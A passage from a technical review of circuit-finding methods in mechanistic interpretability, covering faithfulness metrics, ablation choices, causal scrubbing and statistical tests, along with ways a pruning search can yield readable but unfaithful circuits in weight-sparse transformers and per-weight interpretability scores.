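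Mueller and colleagues use the margin in their benchmark, *MIB*, though they consider no metric perfect. They found that researchers were using "faithfulness" for two different goals, so they replaced it with two scores, each covering a range of circuit sizes. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size (higher is better). The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1 (lower is better). A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 therefore improves CPR but worsens CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition that used the benchmark, suggests CPR for finding parts that help the model do well and CMD for explaining its full algorithm, including undesirable behaviour. CMD is the better choice for a circuit meant to describe a model.

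Very small circuits have little effect on either score, because both give equal weight to equal ranges of size. Sizes up to 5% of the model's edges make up only a twentieth of the total. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead use a logarithmic scale, on which sizes from 0.1% to 5% would take up 57% of the range from 0.1% to 100%. Even 0.1% is large for a weight-sparse model. In a model with 400,000 edges, it would be 400 edges, compared with 9 in the string-closing circuit.

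### What to put in place of a deleted activation

Suppose a node has a value of 5 inside a double-quoted string, 3 inside a single-quoted string and 0 elsewhere. Suppose also that a tenth of the tokens in the training text are inside double-quoted strings and another tenth are inside single-quoted strings. On a double-quoted prompt, the common replacements work out as follows.

| Replacement | Value | Information that remains |
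|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | None about this prompt |
| Mean over the training text | 0.8 | None about this prompt |
| Mean over the task's prompts | 4 | The token is inside a string |
| Value from the paired prompt | 3 | The token is inside a string, but of the wrong kind |
| Random sample from the training text | Usually 0, sometimes 3 or 5 | None, but the value varies between runs |

A mean over the task's prompts preserves whatever those prompts have in common, so the circuit gets that information without computing it. Gao and colleagues average over the pretraining text, so their circuits get much less of this information. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders conclude in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that the ablation partly defines the task. For the name task, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output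 a name, and mean ablation if it should only determine which name.

Miller and colleagues show that the choice of replacement value can change which edges a circuit needs. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a program that computes what proportion of the characters so far are x. One edge carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The circuit can leave out this edge if its value is replaced with one from another input, but must include it under zero ablation, which removes the position information. Earlier tests had judged three search algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, although all three used values from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues instead judged edge-level versions of the algorithms against the circuit defined by values from other inputs, all three recovered it perfectly.

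When deleted nodes take their values from a paired prompt, a circuit can also omit a step, such as copying the variable's name in the variable-type task, because the deleted nodes still supply the right name. Mean ablation removes that name. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues got good scores much more easily with paired prompts, but found the resulting circuits unsatisfying.

The choice of replacement also determines the baseline m(∅). In the example with a full margin of 4.0, replacing every activation with its value from the paired prompt would give a margin of about −4.0 if the model does equally well on both prompts. If the other three margins stayed the same, faithfulness would rise from 0.90 to 0.96 and completeness from 0.20 to 0.65. The circuit would look slightly more sufficient and much less necessary, even though its behavior had not changed.

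Zero ablation gives the model no information about the prompt, but it can still make a task easier. In the replication on English stories, zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation. Choosing between "he" and "she", for example, took about 10 nodes with zeros and about 100 with means. The researcher adopted zero ablation because the circuits were smaller, but later thought that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to low-resource languages, found a related problem in a Llama model. When all other heads were set to zero, a comparison set of heads labelled "near-zero" kept more accuracy than the selected circuit on several languages, yet deleting that set did much less harm than deleting the circuit. Setting the other heads to zero may have just removed interference.

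### How far one circuit's score can move

Miller and colleagues also retested Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name task, which had originally recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's margin. Scores were substantially higher when they ablated edges instead of whole heads. Scores were lower when they used activations from other prompts instead of means, or when they ablated heads at every token position rather than only where the circuit didn't need them. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the means.

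The score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 6 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4.5 and 1. Dividing the average margins gives 2.75/3.25, or 85%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got considerably higher scores by averaging the percentages. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

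Some conclusions hold for more than one kind of replacement value. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation instead of zero ablation and still found that coarse circuits were consistent but not specific, and that neuron circuits were the reverse. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads to find the backups for the name task, using four kinds of replacement value. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with samples, 0.70 with random noise and 0.75 with means. A ranking that took other ablations into account scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four.

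### Causal scrubbing

Ablation tests which nodes matter, but not whether a researcher has described them correctly. Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, tests both by replacing activations inside the circuit as well as outside it. It has two conditions:

1. If the explanation treats two values of a node as equivalent, swapping one for the other must not harm performance.
2. If the explanation treats a node as irrelevant, replacing its value with any value it takes on the training text must not harm performance.

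In the string-closing circuit, the key is supposed to mark an opening quote of either kind, and the value to carry whether it is single or double. For the prompt `print("hello`, a scrubbing test could take the key at the opening quote from any prompt with a quote there, but the value would have to come from another double-quoted prompt. Every node outside the circuit would take its activation from random code. If the model still closed the string correctly, the explanation would pass the test.

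Gao and colleagues say their circuits don't fully meet this standard. Their binarisation experiment, which tests the first condition, worked for some tasks but not others. They also replace irrelevant nodes with a mean, which is a weaker test than using random samples. In early experiments, the second condition alone was much harder to satisfy than the mean-ablation test.

Mean ablation can understate a circuit's loss because it removes the variation in the deleted nodes. Suppose a circuit has a margin of 2, and a node outside it lowers the margin by 0.3 times its activation. The node's activation is 0 on 95% of tokens and 10 on the rest, so its mean is 0.5. Mean ablation gives a margin of 1.85 and a loss of 0.146 nats, which meets the target of 0.15. Replacing the activation with random samples instead gives a margin of 2 in 95% of cases and −1 in the rest, so the average loss is 0.186 nats,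 above the target. A real circuit has thousands of deleted nodes, each of which could add such variation.

Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation by arguing that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help, so the test is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. They add that the deletion test reduces the risk of missing something the model depends on. The first argument is convincing for a circuit chosen in advance, but less so for one found by a search. Even if most combinations of unnatural activations do harm, a search over which nodes to delete can find the few that help. Gao and colleagues accept that full confidence in their circuits will require some form of causal scrubbing.

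The full method takes a lot of computation because it treats every path through the model separately. Even a model with 16 layers and one node per layer would have 65,536 paths if a path could pass through or skip each layer. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced the ACDC search, describes ACDC as testing only the simplest scrubbing hypotheses, in which a path either matters or doesn't.

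Passing the test doesn't prove an explanation correct either. If a node holds 1/x but the researcher thinks it holds x, the test swaps the node's values only between inputs with the same x. Those inputs also have the same 1/x, so the swap changes nothing and the wrong label passes. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses an example of this kind and notes that allowing only linear translations between activations and labels would distinguish the two explanations.

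### Statistical tests of a circuit

A score of 0.90 doesn't show whether the remaining gap is chance. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, designed three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher than each other. The study allowed anything from 40% to 60%. The circuit in the four-prompt example would fail if its pattern continued, because the full model has the larger margin three times out of four.
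- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining model should have no statistical relationship to those of the full model.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

The tests covered six known circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from programs, where the true circuit is known from the program. The other four were for repeating a sequence, completing Python documentation, choosing the right name, and choosing an end year later than the start year.

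| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Repeated sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Names | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the name circuit and about 50% from the year circuit with little effect on faithfulness. A circuit passes the equivalence test when the data fail to show a difference, and the independence test when they fail to show a relationship, so a poor circuit would pass if it were tested on too few prompts. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

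Beating random circuits is much easier. The name and year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits outperformed each of 100 random edge sets of the same size.

When the deletion test used activations from altered prompts, deleting the name or year circuit did more damage than deleting the entire model. This anomaly disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that deletion alone can't establish a circuit's quality. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cap the necessity part of their net score at 1, so the extra damage doesn't raise a circuit's score.

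### What newer benchmarks have settled

*MIB* lets researchers compare search methods on equal terms, partly by fixing the altered prompts, but it doesn't settle which replacement value is best. On GPT-2's name task, edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when the search used activations from altered prompts and 0.29 when it used means. But the benchmark also evaluates circuits with altered prompts, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this favours searches that do the same. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit so they could check the edges directly. On that model, means scored slightly better than altered prompts, 0.78 against 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

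CPR and CMD also measure only the effect of keeping the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues added their necessity and specificity scores to the benchmark's public test set, and the circuits their search method found beat those of a leading rival method on both scores and on CMD. On the name task in GPT-2, the rival's circuits exceeded the full model's margin, which raises CPR.

Some researchers now report the dependence on method as a result in itself. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) takes fixed sets of heads and measures their effects under removal and under patching in both directions, without assuming that one circuit is correct under every method. One could do the same for a weight-sparse circuit with little compute by keeping its nodes fixed, replacing the nodes outside it with zeros, means and random samples in turn, and recording the KL divergence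 from the full model each time. A stricter version would ablate random or adversarially chosen subsets of the outside nodes, so that the circuit's performance couldn't depend on one particular combination of deletions.

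## How a small, readable circuit can misdescribe the model

A circuit can reach the target loss and make sense to a reader, yet work differently from the model it came from. The clearest evidence comes from *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, the replication on English stories. Its sparse models have between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights, and its search follows Gao and colleagues' method except that it sets deleted nodes to zero. The circuits looked interpretable, but the researcher found serious mismatches between them and the full models.

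### A circuit for a task the model never learned

In the ordinary pronoun task, the model has to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and a similar sentence about Mia with "she". For a nonsense version, the researcher changed the correct answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Nothing in the training stories would teach a model to do this. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05 nats over the whole vocabulary, which means it typically gave the nonsense answer a probability above 95%.

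The real task needs only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which the researcher finds somewhat reassuring. But someone who had only the 30-node circuit for the nonsense task couldn't tell from its size or loss that the model never behaves this way. The node counts are also comparable only if both searches use the same kind of ablation. With mean ablation, the real task took about 100 nodes, more than the nonsense task took with zero ablation.

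*Sparse but Not Simpler* describes a similar control in an image classifier. The search had to find circuits that gave one class's answer for images of an unrelated class. Using 19% of the dense model's nodes, the circuits followed this swapped rule with 92.9% accuracy on new images. When the labels were random, accuracy stayed near chance, at 52.5%. This suggests that the search can connect a distinction the model makes, such as the gender of a name, to an output the model never uses it for, but can't easily create a distinction the model doesn't make.

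### Missing attention and changed roles

The attention head in the circuit for "he" and "she" has no query or key nodes, so it averages evenly over all the tokens. In the full model, the same head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit still works because its value nodes respond strongly to names and very weakly to everything else, so even a plain average carries the gender. A reader of the circuit would miss that the model uses attention to pick out the name.

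Nodes can also change their meaning when the search removes their neighbours. The replication gives three examples from the other two tasks.

| Node | In the circuit | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, node 1651 | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Layer 1, attention write 244 | At the last token, its sign gives the gender of the first name | At the last token, it doesn't depend on the first name |
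| Layer 1, MLP write 1455 | Negative on questions, near zero elsewhere | At the last token, it doesn't separate questions from statements |

The first case is the mildest, because male names have higher values than female names in both the circuit and the full model. In the other two, the node can't be doing the same job in the full model as it does in the circuit.

A circuit can misdescribe the model even though the search leaves the weights unchanged. Suppose a node adds the genders of two names, with +1 for female and −1 for male. On prompts where the names have opposite genders, the sum is always 0. If the search deletes the part that supplies the second name's gender, the node's value becomes +1 or −1 depending on the first name. The node now looks like a perfect detector of the first name's gender, although in the full model it is constant on these prompts. Anyone labelling nodes should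 therefore check their activations in the full model as well as in the circuit.

### The right answers from the wrong rule

Another task in the replication is to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The search used only prompts with one male and one female name. On these prompts, two rules always give the right answer, but they give different answers when both names have the same gender.

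| Prompt | Match the first name | Use the opposite gender to the second name |
|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him |
| when leo went to the shop, peter urged | him | her |

The full model gives the correct pronoun an average probability, out of the two pronouns only, of 89% on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender prompts. If the model relied on the second name, the same-gender figure would be near zero, so it must mainly use the first name. The drop is also consistent with the model using the second name a little.

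The researcher ran the search 100 times with different starting masks and prompt orders. Of the 77 circuits that reached the target loss, many gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts because they had kept only the wrong rule. Tests on the original kind of prompt would not have revealed this, because the circuits answered those prompts correctly.

The failure rate may differ in other models. All 100 runs used the same tuned settings, which the researcher notes may have been unlucky. But the experiment shows that a single run is not enough to tell which rule a model uses.

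### How the search produces these circuits

The search's objective doesn't include the full model's answers, so it doesn't reward a circuit for agreeing with the model when the model is wrong or the task is nonsense. In the image classifiers, circuits trained on the true labels could outperform the model they came from. In a classifier with 90% of its weights removed, the circuits separated their class from the others with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the classifier itself.

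#### Amplification by the final normalisation

Deleting nodes shrinks the residual stream. The final normalisation divides by the stream's size, so it amplifies what remains. Suppose the full model has a signal of 10 for the right answer in a stream of size 5. After normalisation the signal is 2, and an output weight of 1.5 gives a logit margin of 3. A circuit that keeps only a tenth of the signal, in a stream of size 0.5, also has a normalised signal of 2 and a margin of 3.

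If the circuit had to use the full model's divisor of 5, its signal would be 0.2 and its margin 0.3, which would raise the loss from 0.05 to 0.55 nats. Because the circuit uses its own smaller divisor, a few nodes can replace many that each contribute a little. The replication confirmed that the stream entering the final normalisation is smaller in the pruned models.

The strength of the effect varies between models. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, fixing the divisors at their full-model values reduced the accuracy of the label-trained circuits by 22.6 percentage points in the dense model and by 11.3 points in the model with 90% of its weights removed. Comparing circuit sizes without accounting for normalisation can therefore favour one model over another.

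#### Cancellation between deleted parts

Suppose three parts of a model affect the margin between the right completion and the wrong one. Part A adds 3, part B adds 2, and part C subtracts 2.

| Parts deleted | Margin | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 0.05 |
| B | 1 | 0.31 |
| C | 5 | 0.01 |
| B and C | 3 | 0.05 |

Deleting B and C together changes nothing, so the search can return A alone. But the model's output depends on both B and C. A reader of this circuit would wrongly predict that damaging B has no effect, or that the margin stays at 3 on text where C is inactive. The circuit also passes the deletion test, because removing A from the full model lowers the margin from 3 to 0.

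Selective deletion can also create an answer that the model doesn't give, even though the weights stay fixed. Suppose four parts contribute +3, +1, −5 and −3 to the margin for a nonsense word. The total is −4, so the model rejects the word. A search optimized to produce that word can delete the two negative parts. This leaves +4, and the circuit chooses the word with 98% probability.

In a comment on the replication, a researcher who works on splitting a model's weights into components reports similar problems in that work. The commenter argues that in a large enough graph, you can get almost any result with very few nodes by deleting sets of important nodes whose effects cancel in just the right way. This applies to both mean and zero ablation.

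### Why the average effect of ablation is the wrong guide

Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation by arguing that unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help. This is reasonable because training adjusted the weights to work with normal activations, so an arbitrary disturbance is unlikely to improve the result.

However, a search selects the ablations that work best. Suppose a random ablation lowers the margin by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 and a bell-shaped distribution. A single ablation chosen in advance would have only about a 2% chance of raising the margin. But if a search tried 1,000 random ablations on the same model and reported the best one, that ablation would typically raise the margin by about 1.2.

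The real number of options is much larger. With GPT-2's proportions, a two-layer model with 1,024 residual channels has about 22,500 nodes, which allow roughly 10^98 different circuits of 30 nodes. Even if misleading circuits are extremely rare, there may be plenty of them, and gradient descent moves the search towards circuits with a low loss. The nonsense pronoun circuit is an example, since its low loss can't be due to the model's ability at the task.

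A circuit found using one set of prompts and one replacement value is more convincing if it still matches the model when tested with different prompts and a different replacement value. A circuit that matches only because effects happen to cancel is less likely to pass this test.

### How far the criticism reaches

The researcher who ran the replication says that the results show a flaw in the pruning algorithm and have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising. This is fair to the training method, which can produce a simple mechanism even if the pruning algorithm finds a different one. It is also fair to the bracket-counting circuit, which Gao and colleagues used to correctly predict failures in the unpruned model.

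But the main numerical evidence for weight-sparse training is that it gives smaller circuits, and those sizes come from the same pruning algorithm. The researcher suggests finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the search to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. The 16-fold difference in size could turn out larger or smaller.

Zero ablation can also make a circuit misleading. Many neurons have a nearly constant activation that later layers rely on, and setting them to zero removes it. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), zeroing 12 neurons in a small Qwen model lowered its margin on questions about capital cities by 27%. Replacing the same neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the values hardly varied between questions. Gao and colleagues' mean ablation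 keeps such constants, so their circuits may be less affected. One commenter on the replication was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, having generally found the opposite.

#### Working parts in random networks

Earlier studies had found that masking an untrained network, without changing its random weights, can make it do well on vision tasks. The replication cites this as a reason to worry that pruning can find circuits that weren't there. A commenter objected that this was just the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large random network contains small subnetworks with a good starting point for training. The commenter compared this to sifting a huge pile of random metal scraps until one happens to work as a screw, which doesn't prove that a screw's shape reveals nothing about its purpose.

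The reply was that the lottery ticket hypothesis concerns subnetworks that are trained after the search finds them, whereas the masking studies never trained the weights. The commenter accepted the correction. The screw comparison is still useful because a circuit that works does implement some mechanism, and one can learn how that mechanism operates. But the masking studies undermine the further conclusion that the model uses it.

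A direct control would be to run the same search on an untrained model with the same shape and sparsity. If the search found circuits about as small as those in the trained model, their size would be weak evidence of what the trained model had learned.

### When several circuits fit

Many circuits can pass the usual tests for one behaviour, even when the task isn't nonsense. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this by checking every possible circuit in a small network. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output that should be 1 when exactly one input is 1. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time.

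Méloux and colleagues then tried to read each circuit as a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR. Each circuit had an average of 536 readings consistent with its activations, for a total of about 45,500 across all the circuits. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't settle which explanation to accept, and they ask why an entirely different explanation should be rejected for having one extra node. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

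Training a toy network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of alternative circuits, at least up to four gates. A weight-sparse language model has to fit many behaviours into few connections, so it may allow fewer alternative circuits than these toy networks do. Nobody has shown this, and enumerating every circuit is impossible at that scale.

Language models raise the same problem. Chen and colleagues found 20 circuits for GPT-2's name task that averaged 99.6% accuracy but had only 11 edges in common out of 7,382. They conclude that the model contains many mechanisms that are active at the same time, but their test doesn't establish this. The circuits passed by giving the right names when all other edges were set to zero, and the pronoun experiment shows that a circuit can pass such a test using a rule the model doesn't mainly follow.

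Yavuz found that separate sets of neurons could change a model's answer in the same way. The study tested three small models on questions that needed two steps, such as naming the villain opposed to the main character of *The Lion King*. For 28 of 32 questions, replacing the activations of 12 neurons with those from the first step alone made the model prefer the intermediate answer to the final one, such as "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer. This was more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data.

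#### Different circuits, same computation?

Two circuits can contain different edges and still implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studies a copying task with common and rare tokens. The circuits for different token frequencies looked specialised, but each worked about as well on the others' prompts. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared across most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small models to use two different mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference.

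Other circuits are not interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable analysis choices, and the resulting circuits differed in function as well as structure. The two pronoun rules also differ in function, since they give opposite answers on same-gender prompts. Overlap is therefore a poor guide to whether two circuits function alike, and a researcher has to run both on prompts where they might disagree.

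Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that two formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. If two circuits predict the model's behaviour equally well, including its responses to interventions, either may be good enough for practical use. The wrong pronoun rule would still fail that standard.

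### Repairing the search

The simplest fix is to reward a circuit for matching the full model instead of for predicting the right answer. This would rule out the nonsense circuit, because the model doesn't predict "is" after "when leo went to the woods,". It also makes the results more consistent. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on the name task with different random seeds, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.06 using task loss and 0.34 using KL divergence from the full model over the whole vocabulary. However, the circuits found with KL divergence were larger, with about 500 edges instead of 320.

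But a circuit that matches the model on opposite-gender prompts can't show which pronoun rule the model uses, because both rules give the same answers on those prompts. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the circuit is faithful either, since every run could find the same shortcut.

#### Fixing the normalisation

Saving the full model's normalisation divisors and using them in the circuit stops the amplification. The replication tried this on the two-name task. The circuits generalised better to same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 residual channels, but worse in the model with 1,024. The researcher found this surprising and couldn't rule out unlucky tuned settings, but still considers fixed divisors the right choice in principle. The mixed result suggests that amplification is only one of the problems.

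Fixed divisors can also make the search unstable. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, some activations became far larger than normal, and dividing them by the saved value caused numerical overflow. Nine circuits ended up with no nodes. The solution was to divide by the larger of the saved and current values, which prevents amplification but still shrinks unusually large activations.

#### Testing many combinations of deletions

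Cancellation depends on deleting a particular combination of nodes, so another fix is to vary the combination. The commenter who described the cancellation problem proposes two opposing searches. One chooses which nodes to keep, and the other uses gradients to choose which of the remaining nodes to delete so that the loss is as high as possible. The circuit passes only if its loss stays low despite these deletions.

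In the three-part example, the second search would delete B and leave C running. The margin would fall to 1 and the loss would rise to 0.31, so A alone would fail. A circuit with all three parts would keep a margin of 3. Leaving some outside nodes running also restores part of the residual stream's normal size, so a circuit can't rely on amplification. The commenter therefore thinks this test makes fixed divisors unnecessary.

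Testing random combinations of deletions takes less compute than searching for the worst case, but it is less strict. Suppose a circuit has a margin of 3, and there are 100 pairs of nodes outside it, with one node in each pair adding 0.2 to the margin and the other subtracting 0.2. If each of these nodes has an even chance of being deleted, the margin varies with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the circuit still gives the right answer about 98% of the time. A search for the worst case would delete every helpful node and leave every harmful one, which lowers the margin to −17.

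Such a strict test can also reject good circuits, because a search that adapts to each prompt can exploit random noise. To limit this, the commenter's group uses one set of deletions for a whole batch of prompts in the second search. Noise that helps on some prompts and hurts on others then mostly averages out. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses adversarial deletions of this kind when training its decomposition of a model's weights, but the method is still a proposal for weight-sparse circuits.

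#### Using held-out prompts and repeated runs

None of these changes can distinguish two rules that agree on every prompt used in the search. Adding some same-gender sentences to the search would remove the pronoun shortcut, but others should be held out to test the resulting circuit.

Repeated runs help identify which parts of a circuit are stable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. Used alone, this could make the pronoun problem worse, because if most runs find the wrong rule, its edges will be kept. It is safer to first compare each run with the full model on held-out prompts, discard the runs that don't match it, and then look for shared nodes. The final circuit needs to be tested on another set of new prompts, because the first set influenced the choice.

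It is hard to check whether a circuit is missing important nodes. The replication ranked the full model's nodes by how much ablating each one raised the task loss, then counted how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But the missing nodes were often active on most tokens with no clear pattern, and may only keep the other activations in their normal range, as a constant bias would. A faithful circuit might have to include them, even though they would explain almost nothing about how the model chooses a pronoun.

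## Whether nodes and weights keep their meaning outside the task

The labels in a circuit describe what its nodes do on the task's prompts, but a node can do other things on other text. Suppose a neuron reads two residual channels with equal weights, one active at opening quotes and the other at the word `return`. If the string-closing prompts never contain `return`, the neuron looks like a perfect quote detector on them. But if `return` is twice as common as an opening quote in ordinary code, two thirds of the neuron's activity there comes from `return`.

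A label that holds only on the task is enough to explain how the model closes strings. It doesn't help researchers find behaviours that nobody has thought of, because the search can't start without a task. If every node and weight had one meaning on all text, a researcher could pick any node, follow its edges and identify a circuit without writing a prompt. Gao and colleagues call this a unique promise of sparse circuits. They also describe their circuits as global, but in the weaker sense that one circuit serves every prompt in a task.

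### The edges a circuit leaves out

A rough way to measure the gap is to compare the number of edges a circuit's parts have in the whole model with the number in the circuit diagram.

| Neurons and attention channels | Number | All their edges | Average each | Edges in the circuit diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 4 | 41 | 10 | 9 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 | 14 | not reported |
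| Counting brackets, simplified | 6 | 283 | 47 | 4 |
| Counting brackets, omitted parts | 59 | 1,217 | 21 | none |

Gao and colleagues are optimistic about tracing the string-closing circuit without task data, but less optimistic about the other two circuits. Counting edges measures how much there is to explain but not how difficult each edge is. Many of the 32 unused string-closing edges might have negligible effects or closely related functions. But each leads to another node with its own edges, so the number of edges to follow grows quickly with each step from the starting point.

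### Nodes on ordinary text

Gao and colleagues also checked whether nodes in the string-closing circuit mean the same thing across all of the pretraining text, and found that some do but others don't. The best example of one that does is the attention layer's write to channel 83, which carries the quote type to the end of the string. On ordinary code, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They chose this node because it was unusually clean.

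They also looked at randomly chosen residual reads, excluding dead ones, and found them "somewhat interpretable". They add that models this small are unlikely to represent very complex concepts. The training rule that guarantees every neuron a few nonzero weights may also have made the random nodes look less interpretable.

In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced automatic labels for all the MLP neurons and residual channels in one of these models, so readers can now inspect many more nodes. The labels treat positive and negative activations separately because both carry meaning. For example, one neuron is strongly positive on the keyword `for` and strongly negative on the function name `sorted`. Lin and colleagues warn that the work is not fully validated.

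*Sparse Transformer* inspected 20 randomly sampled neurons by hand in its activation-sparse model, and each responded to a recognisable concept on general text. But circuits also include connections, which need separate explanations.

### Writing a rule for each weight

Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim test individual weights. Their standard, which Lin and colleagues quote, is whether someone can write a short program that predicts when a weight matters. In the July 2026 version of the study, a language model writes the programs. The procedure for one weight is:

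1. Set the weight to zero, run the model on a large body of text, and measure how much the next-token probabilities change at each position. Keep the positions that account for 90% of the total change.
2. Show these positions to a language model and ask for a rule, written as a Python function, that is true where the weight matters. A rule for the `import` keyword, for example, checks whether the current token is `import` or `from`. Collect 100 candidate rules.
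3. Delete the weight everywhere except where the rule is true, and measure the loss. Then delete it everywhere except where the rule is false, and measure the loss again.
4. Repeat the measurements for the best rule on text that the language model has not seen.

The two measurements in step 3 give two scores. If L is the loss of the intact model, L₀ the loss with the weight deleted everywhere, and Lᵣ the loss with the weight restored only where the rule is true, then

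recovery = 1 − (Lᵣ − L) / (L₀ − L)

The inverse score uses the same formula, but with the weight restored only where the rule is false. Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring it only where the rule is true lowers the loss to 2.3401, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only where the rule is false lowers the loss to 2.3409, so the inverse score is 0.1. A weight passes if recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse score is at most 0.25, and the rule is true at no more than half of all positions.

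The limit on coverage excludes rules that pass by being true almost everywhere. A rule that was true at a random 40% of positions would recover about 40% of the effect and leave 60% for its negation, so it would fail both tests. Recovery can exceed 1. In the English-language model from *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, one weight has a rule for the word "as" with a recovery of 1.22 and an inverse of −0.22. The weight improves predictions where the rule is true and slightly worsens them elsewhere, so the model would predict better if the weight acted only where the rule is true.

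#### How many weights pass

A weight can pass by luck on one sample of text, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim rescored every weight on ten separate samples. Their robust rate counts only weights that pass and stay confidently above the level expected of an uninterpretable weight. It was 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' code model, 9.6% in the replication's sparse model, 1.5% in the replication's dense model, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text.

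The sparse replication model's rate is about six times the dense one's. This is the fairest comparison because the two models share an architecture and training text. Repeated sampling matters most for the dense models. In the sparse models, 85% to 90% of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between weights, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m, where about half of the variation depended on which text the researchers happened to use. An earlier abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reported rates of 17% to 35% for the sparse models and 5% to 9% for the dense ones under a looser test. The stricter test lowered both ranges but increased the ratio of sparse to dense rates.

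The rates also depend on which language model writes the rules. Across four such models, the share of weights passing the 0.75 threshold differed by up to about 30 percentage points, and stronger models found more rules. The four transformers ranked in the same order whichever model wrote the rules, so the comparison between sparse and dense transformers is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

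#### What the rules add to a neuron's label

One neuron in the code model is active mainly on numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and the pipeline generated separate rules for them, including ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. "Detects digits" is a fair summary of the neuron's activity, but its weights show that the response combines narrower cases.

A neuron in the replication's sparse model appears to detect speech verbs such as "said" and "whispered". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the largest effects. Six raise its activation on speech verbs. Three lower it on verbs of thinking such as "believed", and one lowers it on "would" and "could". Seven respond to punctuation and three to particular words or phrases. The suppressing weights stop the neuron from responding to similar words, which would be hard to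 discover from a list of the texts that activate it most. However, some of the 20 rules fail the test on their own, and the effects of the other 66 weights were too small to measure.

The string-closing circuit uses one incoming edge for each of its two quote-detecting neurons. The pipeline's language model also wrote rules for some of these neurons' other input weights, describing quotation marks in particular places, such as dictionary entries and items in a list. If these rules are right, part of what the circuit leaves out is closely related to the task, which supports the optimism about tracing it from the weights. However, the effects of some of these weights were too small to measure reliably.

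### What the rules leave unexplained

If the string-closing components were typical of the code model, only about six of their 41 edges would have a reliable rule. Some of the other edges may not matter. Weights with larger effects are more likely to have a reliable rule, and when a weight's effect is tiny, numerical noise can be larger than the change a rule has to predict.

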